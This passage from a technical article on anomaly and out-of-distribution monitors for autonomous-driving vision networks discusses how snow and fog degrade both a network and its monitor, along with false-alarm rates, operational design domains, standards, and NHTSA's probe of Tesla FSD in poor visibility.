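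Their tests include images of known classes from other sources. In one test, a network trained on handwritten digits has to accept photographed house numbers as digits while rejecting letters and clothes. In another, a network trained to recognise COVID-19 in chest X-rays from one source has to accept X-rays from other hospitals. In the digit test, the energy score did not separate known classes from unknown ones and rated images from all groups as familiar.

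Yang and colleagues propose a score called SEM, which tries to subtract the environment. It splits the features x into a part xₛ for meaning and a part xₙ for style, and assumes that the two are independent, so that p(x) = p(xₛ) · p(xₙ). Then

SEM(x) = log p(xₛ) = log p(x) − log p(xₙ)

SEM estimates p(x) from the network's final features and p(xₙ) from the mean and standard deviation of each feature map in the first layer, which mostly reflect style. A higher SEM score means a more familiar image. The numbers below are invented.

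| Image | log p(x) | log p(xₙ) | SEM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry street | −15 | −5 | −10 |
| Dry street with a mattress | −35 | −5 | −30 |
| Snowy street | −40 | −30 | −10 |
| Dry street with a large foam board close to the camera | −35 | −25 | −10 |

Density alone rates the snowy street as more unusual than the mattress, and subtracting the style corrects this. But the foam board is unusual mainly because it is white, and SEM treats whiteness as style, so the board passes as an ordinary street. Under the independence assumption, SEM attributes whiteness to the environment even when it belongs to a new object. Yang and colleagues report that SEM clearly outperformed earlier scores on their three benchmarks, which contain no road scenes.

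*Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving* takes the opposite view, that a monitor should report new environments as well as new objects, because nobody can guarantee that a vision network works under unfamiliar lighting or weather. The two views give different answers in only one of four cases, when the environment is new but the objects are not.

| Scene | Known classes in new weather are normal | New weather is a reason for an alarm |
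|---|---|---|
| Clear street | No alarm | No alarm |
| Clear street with a mattress | Alarm | Alarm |
| Snowy street | No alarm | Alarm |
| Snowy street with a mattress | Alarm, because of the mattress | Alarm, for either reason |
| Meaning of an alarm | Something here is outside the class list | The labels for this image may be wrong |

The last row explains most of the disagreement. If an alarm means "unknown object", an alarm on every snowy street is useless. If it means "do not rely on the labels", whether it is justified depends on how much less accurate the labels become, which varies between environments. Simulated smog made PEBAL's labels much less accurate, which would justify a warning. UNO labelled Indian streets only slightly less accurately after training on Cityscapes than after training on local data, so a warning on every Indian street would be hard to justify.

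Training one network for both purposes can make it worse at one of them. In a test by Li and colleagues, outlier exposure made a small image classifier better at detecting most kinds of unknown object, but cut its accuracy on known classes in changed conditions by more than 10%. They recommend choosing between the goals in advance. They also point out that engineers deliberately design networks whose predictions stay stable under mild environmental shifts, so those predictions are a poor signal that a shift has occurred.

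### A separate monitor for the scene

A car can check for new environments and new objects separately. An image-level monitor gives the whole image one score for how far it departs from the training images, and a pixel-level detector looks for new objects. The monitor doesn't have to tell snow from foam, because the white patch is unlike Cityscapes either way. It can also use a different network from the detector, so that smog is less likely to disrupt both at once. ATTA similarly estimates image-level shift, but uses the estimate to correct the statistics of the network that also finds the objects.

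The monitor in the 2025 benchmark uses an unmodified pretrained image network to convert each Cityscapes training image into one list of features. A density model then learns how these features are distributed. The monitor computes the density of each new image under this model and raises an alarm if it is too low. The simplest of the five models tested compares the new image's features with the average of the training features. The most complex, a normalising flow, learns a reversible mapping from the features to a standard bell curve, which lets it calculate the density exactly. None of the five requires examples of anomalies or access to the car's segmentation network.

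The next table shows results with normalising flows for three pretrained networks. The figures are FPR95 with familiar images as the positive class, so each is the share of unfamiliar images that the monitor misses. Grounding DINO detects objects from text descriptions, and CLIP was trained to match images with captions.

| Test images | Kind of change | Grounding DINO | CLIP | DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
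| Lost and Found | Objects | 16% | 37% | 46% |
| Cityscapes with painted-in objects | Objects | 2% | 43% | 69% |
| Cityscapes with light synthetic fog | Environment | 36% | 67% | 83% |
| Cityscapes with dense synthetic fog | Environment | 0% | 21% | 54% |
| Real rain (ACDC) | Environment | 35% | 22% | 58% |
| Real snow (ACDC) | Environment | 4% | 3% | 28% |
| RoadObstacle21 | Both | 0% | 0% | 0% |
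| Indian Driving Dataset | Both | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The results for real snow are the most relevant and fairly convincing. The developers added clear-weather images from ACDC to the training data and to the familiar test images, so the monitor could not recognise the snowy images from ACDC's camera alone. The perfect results on the last two sets are weaker evidence, because those images differ from Cityscapes in camera, country and scenery as well as in objects, and any of these differences could have triggered the alarm. Results on Lost and Found may also partly reflect its different streets. The painted-in objects avoid that problem, but may contain traces left by the image generator.

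DINOv2 is the worst of the three at detecting fog, rain and snow. This is a defect in a monitor of the environment but could be an advantage in an object detector that should ignore the weather. PixOOD, which uses DINOv2, kept its accuracy on the Indian road surface after training on Cityscapes, which is consistent with this.

The monitor's score still doesn't distinguish new objects from new environments. With Grounding DINO, it raises the same alarm for most images with lost cargo and most images in snow. The developers intended this, but a car needs a second signal to determine the cause of an alarm.

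GradNorm, one of the older methods in the comparison, might detect new environments while ignoring new objects. It scores an image using the gradients inside the segmentation network. Its AUROC was 98% for dense synthetic fog and 99% for synthetic rain, but only 45% for painted-in objects, slightly worse than guessing. On Lost and Found, however, its AUROC was 80%, so it may respond to real objects or to small differences between streets. The energy score, applied to whole images, was no better than guessing on any of these four sets.

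An alarm is more useful if it predicts wrong labels. To test whether the monitor's does, the developers took segmentation networks trained on Cityscapes, ran them on the Indian Driving Dataset and discarded the images that the monitor rated least familiar. For a ResNet-50 network, average IoU was 43.6% on all images, 46.9% on the most familiar half and 49.4% on the most familiar quarter. The monitor's score is only loosely related to labelling errors, since discarding three quarters of the images raised IoU by less than six points, to a level that was still low.

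Combining the two outputs gives four cases.

| Image-level monitor | Pixel-level detector | Likely situation |
|---|---|---|
| No alarm | Nothing flagged | Familiar street with no unknown object |
| No alarm | One compact region flagged | Unknown object on a familiar street |
| Alarm | Nothing flagged | New environment, or an unknown object that the pixel-level detector missed |
| Alarm | Much of the road flagged | New environment, with or without an unknown object |

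In the second case, the car can brake or steer around the region. In the fourth, the monitor's warning explains why the detector has flagged half the road, but neither output shows whether a mattress is lying in the snow. The car can then slow down, rely more on height measurements or hand over to a person. This arrangement is weaker in light fog, where the best monitor in the table missed 36% of images. A detector sensitive to thin fog could then flag ordinary road without any warning that the environment had changed.

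## Robustness as a requirement on safety monitors

A safety monitor is most useful when the network it monitors makes errors, and networks make more errors in snow, in fog and on unfamiliar streets. If these conditions also weaken the monitor, a small share of driving can account for nearly all the undetected errors.

### Where undetected errors come from

Suppose a car drives in clear weather 95% of the time and in snow the other 5%. In clear weather, its network makes an error in 0.1% of camera frames, and the monitor misses 5% of those errors. In snow, the network makes an error in 5% of frames, and the monitor misses 60% of those errors. These rates are only illustrative, though Laskar and colleagues found that detectors did far worse in low light than by day. The table applies these rates to one million frames.

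| Weather | Frames | Errors by the network | Errors the monitor misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 950,000 | 950 | 48 |
| Snow | 50,000 | 2,500 | 1,500 |
| Both | 1,000,000 | 3,450 | 1,548 |

Snowy frames make up 5% of the total but account for 97% of the undetected errors. A carmaker that tests the monitor only in clear weather and applies the 5% miss rate measured there to all 3,450 errors would expect about 173 to go undetected, but the true number is nine times as high.

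Using the monitor's average miss rate does not correct the estimate. Weighted by driving time, that average is 7.75%, which gives 267 undetected errors, still almost six times too few. Let w be the share of driving in a given condition, e the network's error rate there and m the monitor's miss rate. Then

Σ w · e · m = (average of e) · (average of m) + Cov(e, m)

where the sum, averages and covariance run over all conditions, weighted by driving time. The covariance is positive when the monitor tends to be worst in the same conditions as the network. In this example it accounts for 83% of the undetected errors.

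A monitor that kept its 5% miss rate in snow would miss 125 errors there, more than twice as many as in all the clear driving. The network makes 50 times as many errors per frame in snow as in clear weather, so the monitor could miss only 0.1% of them to keep undetected errors equally rare. It therefore has to be much better in snow just to keep the level of safety constant. Removing every miss in clear weather would cut the total number of misses by 3%, while halving the miss rate in snow would cut it by 48%.

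### Why the network and its monitor fail together

A network and its monitor can share a camera, training images and weights. Glare that washes out the picture removes information that both need. If both were trained only on Cityscapes, neither has any information about snow. A monitor score computed from the network's logits is affected by the same distorted features as the predicted labels. Giving the monitor a separate network means it no longer shares the weights, but it still shares the camera and the training images.

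*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) measured this outside driving, using a network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. The researchers trained the network on 6,410 synthetic images of 22 runways and tested it on 2,212 images of 79 other runways. They counted its output as wrong if it missed the runway, reported one that was not there or placed it too inaccurately. They then added fog, blur, noise and extra brightness to copies of the test images, each at three strengths.

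The team compared two monitors on these images. One reads values from the network's last layer and flags those outside the ranges that accompanied correct detections in training. The other computes the image's brightness, saturation, entropy and amount of edges, without using the network, and flags the image if any of the four is extreme compared with the training images. The percentages for the monitors are derived from the team's published results.

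| Test images | Wrong images, no monitor | Network-based monitor: wrong images caught | Network-based monitor: correct images rejected | Image-statistics monitor: wrong images caught | Image-statistics monitor: correct images rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 20.2% | 20% | 8% | 20% | 19% |
| Light fog | 24.2% | 21% | 10% | 37% | 41% |
| Heavy fog | 29.3% | 27% | 13% | 96% | 94% |
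| Medium frosted blur | 38.6% | 16% | 18% | 16% | 22% |
| Strong brightening | 60.5% | 34% | 25% | 100% | 100% |
| Strong noise | 81.6% | 6% | 46% | 100% | 100% |

Under strong noise, the network got four images in five wrong, and its monitor caught only 6% of these errors. The monitor also rejected 46% of the images that the network had got right, so it was more likely to reject a correct result than a wrong one. Dario and colleagues attribute such results to the monitor's dependence on the network, since whatever disturbs one disturbs the other. But the effect depends on the kind of damage. On undamaged images, the same monitor missed 80% of errors. It caught a larger share under strong brightening and about the same share in fog.

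The image-statistics monitor shows the opposite problem. It caught every error in strong noise because it rejected every image. In heavy fog, it rejected nearly all of the 71% of images that the network still got right. On undamaged images, it did no better than chance, since the network was wrong on 21% of the images it flagged and 20% of all images. The monitor also missed most errors under frosted blur, presumably because this blur changes the four statistics very little. Independence from the network therefore helps only if the monitor measures something that changes when the network fails.

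Dario and colleagues consider the mass rejections acceptable because such damage is rare in practice. That may hold for an aircraft that lands only in good weather, but a car in a snowy country would lose its automated functions for much of the winter, including on days when the network performs well.

### False alarms per hour

A camera that records 10 frames a second produces 36,000 an hour. If the monitor raises a false alarm on 0.1% of them, and each of those frames counts as a separate alarm, it raises 36 false alarms an hour, or one every 100 seconds. A false-alarm rate that looks negligible in a benchmark table can therefore be intolerable in a car. For one false alarm in 100 hours, the rate would have to be about one in 3.6 million frames.

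Alarms in neighbouring frames usually have the same cause. If each odd shadow triggers ten frames in a row, the 36 alarms come from about four separate events. Designers can also require an alarm to persist for, say, three consecutive frames. If false alarms were independent from frame to frame, this would reduce them from 36 an hour to one in about 28,000 hours, but it would delay a genuine alarm by 0.2 seconds, or three metres at 50 km/h. A snowbank looks strange in every frame, though, so the rule suppresses brief false alarms but does almost nothing about those caused by a change of environment.

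Snow can sharply raise the false-alarm rate of a monitor whose threshold was set on clear-weather images. If 10% of frames triggered false alarms, the car would produce one every second. If each alarm sounds a warning, the driver soon ignores the warnings or switches the monitor off. In the invented example, switching it off in snow raises the number of undetected errors there from 1,500 to 2,500. If the driver never switches it back on, undetected errors in clear weather also rise, from 48 to 950.

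If each alarm triggers braking instead, the car stops needlessly and the vehicle behind may hit it. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an inquiry in 2022 into unexpected braking in 695,000 Teslas, though not in connection with anomaly detectors. It closed the inquiry in July 2026, citing a low demonstrated hazard to drivers, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026).

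Adding monitors increases false alarms. On undamaged images, Dario and colleagues combined their two monitors with a third that checks the aircraft's position and attitude. The three caught 48% of the errors and rejected 39% of the correct images. They conclude that monitors of this kind make a system unavailable too often for safety-critical use.

Designers can set the alarm threshold by comparing the harm of a missed error with that of a false alarm. If a missed error does 100 times as much harm, an alarm is worthwhile whenever the odds of an error exceed 1 to 100. In clear weather, the odds for an average frame are 1 to 999, so the monitor should raise an alarm only when its score indicates that an error is about ten times as likely as usual. In snow, the odds for an average frame are 1 to 19. An alarm on every snowy frame would then be worthwhile, which amounts to not using the network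 in snow. Unless the network itself improves, the threshold should therefore be lowered in snow rather than raised to keep drivers from complaining.

### Operating conditions and official requirements

A system's operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions in which it is intended to operate safely. The term comes from automated driving, and an ODD can restrict operation to certain weather, road types, regions or times of day. According to Dario and colleagues, the European aviation safety regulator has adopted a similar definition for AI components in aircraft.

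In the invented example, excluding snow from the ODD rules out 5% of driving and removes 97% of the undetected errors, but the car has to detect the snow. If it detects 90% of snowy frames and hands over to the driver on those, about 150 undetected errors remain in the other 10%, three times as many as in clear weather.

The runway project shows how a written limit can go unenforced. Its ODD requires clear daylight without fog or rain, but the dataset has no weather information for its images, so the monitor meant to enforce the ODD could check only whether the aircraft was within the expected approach path. When the team added fog to the images, the recorded position stayed the same and the monitor could not detect the change. Some of the training data also fell outside the ODD at first, as only 64% of the 12,212 original training images lay within the approach path. A car needs an independent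 way to measure each condition that its ODD excludes, such as a rain sensor, a thermometer or a visibility estimate.

The main industry standards address the same problem in general terms. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when nothing in the vehicle has broken but its sensors or software cannot cope with a situation. It calls for manufacturers to look for the conditions that trigger such failures, and snow is an obvious candidate for a camera-based system. ISO/PAS 8800 deals specifically with AI components in road vehicles. UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products, calls for a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the product is acceptably safe. None of the three sets a maximum miss rate or false-alarm rate for monitors that detect unknown objects, so manufacturers have to choose and defend their own.

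Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be suitably accurate and robust throughout their lifetime. They must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, including those that arise from their environment. The article lists backup and fail-safe plans as one way to achieve this. It does not apply directly to cars covered by the EU's vehicle approval rules, but the Act requires lawmakers to take such requirements into account when they write new vehicle rules.

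China's mandatory national standard for automated driving, GB 44721-2026, takes effect on 1 July 2027. It sets performance requirements for responding to hazards and calls for confirmatory tests by outside organisations, according to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars*.

### Tesla's driver assistance in poor visibility

An American investigation concerns the component of Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) that is meant to detect when the cameras' view is poor and warn the driver in time. The system steers, accelerates and brakes, but the driver has to watch the road and be ready to take over. NHTSA calls the component the degradation detection system, and it does the job of an image-level monitor.

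In October 2024, after four crash reports, NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation of how FSD detects and responds to reduced visibility. It upgraded the case to an engineering analysis on 18 March 2026, according to its *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026). NHTSA wrote that in the crashes it had reviewed, the system did not recognise common conditions that impaired its cameras, such as glare and airborne particles, or did not warn the driver until immediately before the crash.

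Tesla's answers revealed further crashes of this kind. In each, the system had also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it, according to the regulator's text in Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions*. Poor images apparently caused both the driving software and the component that should have flagged them to fail, as one would expect when both rely on the same cameras. Tesla released an update to the detection system after a fatal collision with a pedestrian, but Jalopnik reports that the update would have affected only three of the nine crashes under review.

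The crashes cannot be used to estimate how often the monitor fails, because investigators collect cases in which something went wrong, not drives on which a timely warning prevented a crash. The count of nine could also be too low, since Tesla said that limits in its data and labelling prevented it from identifying all such crashes consistently.

In July 2026, the agency sent Tesla a 24-part request for information. According to Electrek (2026), the requested material includes an internal document titled "Radar Saves Us". Tesla stopped using radar for this system in 2021. Radar works largely unimpaired in glare, fog and dust, so it could have given the car a measurement that did not depend on the cameras. An engineering analysis is the last step before the agency closes a case or pushes for a recall. Digital Trends reported that the case was still at this stage in October 2026 and covered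 an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles, and that one of the nine crashes was fatal.

### Predicting errors instead of unfamiliar input

Some researchers argue that a monitor should not look for unfamiliar input at all. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, define the ideal monitor by the network's errors. If f(x) is the network's output for an input x and Ω(x) is the correct output, then

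ideal monitor: raise an alarm if and only if f(x) ≠ Ω(x)

ideal out-of-distribution detector: raise an alarm if and only if x does not come from the training distribution

An out-of-distribution detector rejects a good result when the network labels an unfamiliar image correctly, and it lets an error through when the network fails on an ordinary image.

In one example, Guérin and colleagues brightened small photographs that a network sorts into ten classes. The network's accuracy fell from 93.7% on the originals to 80.4%, 55.2% and 37.9% as the brightening increased. The next table gives the result at each strength for a test with equal numbers of original and brightened images, where a perfect detector flags exactly the brightened ones.

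| Brightening factor | Network's errors that the perfect detector catches | Flagged images that the network had labelled correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 76% | 80% |
| 3 | 88% | 55% |
| 4 | 91% | 38% |

This detector has an AUROC of 100%, a perfect score on the usual measure. As a safety monitor at the mildest strength, it misses a quarter of the errors, and four out of five of its alarms are needless.

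Guérin and colleagues ran the same check with a simulated perfect detector on 27 test sets and two networks. Even when the unfamiliar images showed objects the network had no class for, the detector missed more than 7% of the network's errors in most cases. It missed more when the images showed known classes in altered conditions or had been deliberately manipulated. The team also compared six real monitors, and their ranking depended on whether the task was to catch errors or unfamiliar images. A method called Outside-the-Box was clearly the most cautious when judged on catching errors, but not when judged on catching unfamiliar images.

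Other work on image classifiers supports this view. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022) calls for tests that use the classifier's actual failures, from varied causes. *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection* (2026) cites several studies in which out-of-distribution detection methods predicted failures poorly. *Typicalness-Aware Learning for Failure Detection* (2024) describes a target for monitors that suits snowy roads well, which is to accept correct outputs even when conditions have changed and reject wrong outputs whatever their cause.

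The two targets differ mainly over the snowy street, because any label the network gives the mattress is an error anyway.

But predicting errors does not avoid the difficulty of the white patch on the road. If the network labels the patch "road", a monitor that learned only from Cityscapes cannot tell whether that is an error. The monitor also has few errors to learn from. The network in Guérin and colleagues' experiments misclassified only 127 of its 50,000 training images, and none of those would show what goes wrong in a snowstorm. When the team left these errors out of the examples of normal behaviour, Outside-the-Box caught 77% of errors on average instead of 75%, with about the same precision.

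Guérin and colleagues also left open how to set the threshold. For the monitors that need one, they used the threshold that best balanced precision and recall on the test labels, which a car does not have. In semantic segmentation, someone also has to decide which errors the monitor should catch. A network that labels a few pixels of a distant tree as building has made an error, but the car has no reason to stop. An alarm that responds to every wrong pixel will sound on practically every frame.

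The later runway study, which Guérin co-wrote, keeps error prediction but no longer relies on it alone. Dario and colleagues place monitors of the operating conditions and of the input before the network, and a monitor that looks for signs of error after it. They do this because the error monitor was less reliable on damaged images than a check that ignores the network. They also propose reserving the term "out-of-distribution monitor" for methods that examine the input itself. Under that definition, the softmax, energy and Mahalanobis scores are all error monitors, because they are computed from the network's outputs or features. This naming makes it easier to notice their shared weakness, which is that they do not give a carmaker a check independent of the network.

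### What a test of a monitor should contain

Designers should fix a monitor's threshold before testing it, but FPR95 sets the threshold using the test labels. *DriveOSS* does better in one task by keeping the threshold from its validation drives. However, those drives include snow and anomalies, so the threshold reflects information that designers would not have about a new environment. A stricter version of this task would set the threshold on clear, cloudy, rainy and night drives and then test on snow. Image-level monitors need the same care, because the one in *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving* sets its threshold using a few unfamiliar images.

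Evaluations should report results separately for each condition, including the network's error rate and the monitor's miss and false-alarm rates. A carmaker can then weight them by the driving it expects. With the invented rates, a car that spends 0.1% of its time in snow has 80 undetected errors per million frames and one that spends 30% of its time there has about 9,000, so no single average is informative for both.

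The test also needs unknown objects in the changed environment, because a detector can do well on lost cargo in summer and on empty streets in winter and still miss cargo in snow. Four groups of recordings cover familiar and changed conditions, each with and without unknown objects. The objects should be real and present when the camera records the scene. *DriveOSS* uses objects placed on or beside the road in real weather, and its training routes do not overlap with the routes that contain unknown objects, so a detector cannot do better by recognising the place.

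Testing a detector on one dataset is not enough, even if that dataset contains bad weather. Shoeb and colleagues list results on RoadObstacle21 and on a version of Lost and Found with 1,043 test images. RbA has an FPR95 of 0.08% on RoadObstacle21 and 22.57% on Lost and Found, although Lost and Found resembles Cityscapes more closely. JSR-Net does worse on RoadObstacle21 (28.86%) than on Lost and Found (6.59%). RoadObstacle21 contains only 31 different obstacles, so a few unusual ones could change a detector's rank.

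Measuring the number of false alarms per hour requires long recordings. If false alarms occur independently at a rate of λ per hour, the chance of recording none in T hours is exp(−λT). To be 95% confident that the rate is below one in 100 hours, a tester needs about 300 hours without a false alarm in each condition. The snow part of the *DriveOSS* test has 352 frames at 10 frames a second, or 35 seconds of driving. A monitor that raised no alarms in those 35 seconds could still produce about 300 false alarms an hour. Recording more ordinary driving takes relatively little work, because a person only has to check each alarm, not label every pixel.

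Finally, the test should run the monitor together with the network it will watch. Guérin and colleagues point out that different networks make different errors, so the ideal monitor for one is not ideal for another. This also applies to new versions of the same network, so a carmaker would have to repeat the test, in both snow and sunshine, each time it updates the network in cars already on the road.
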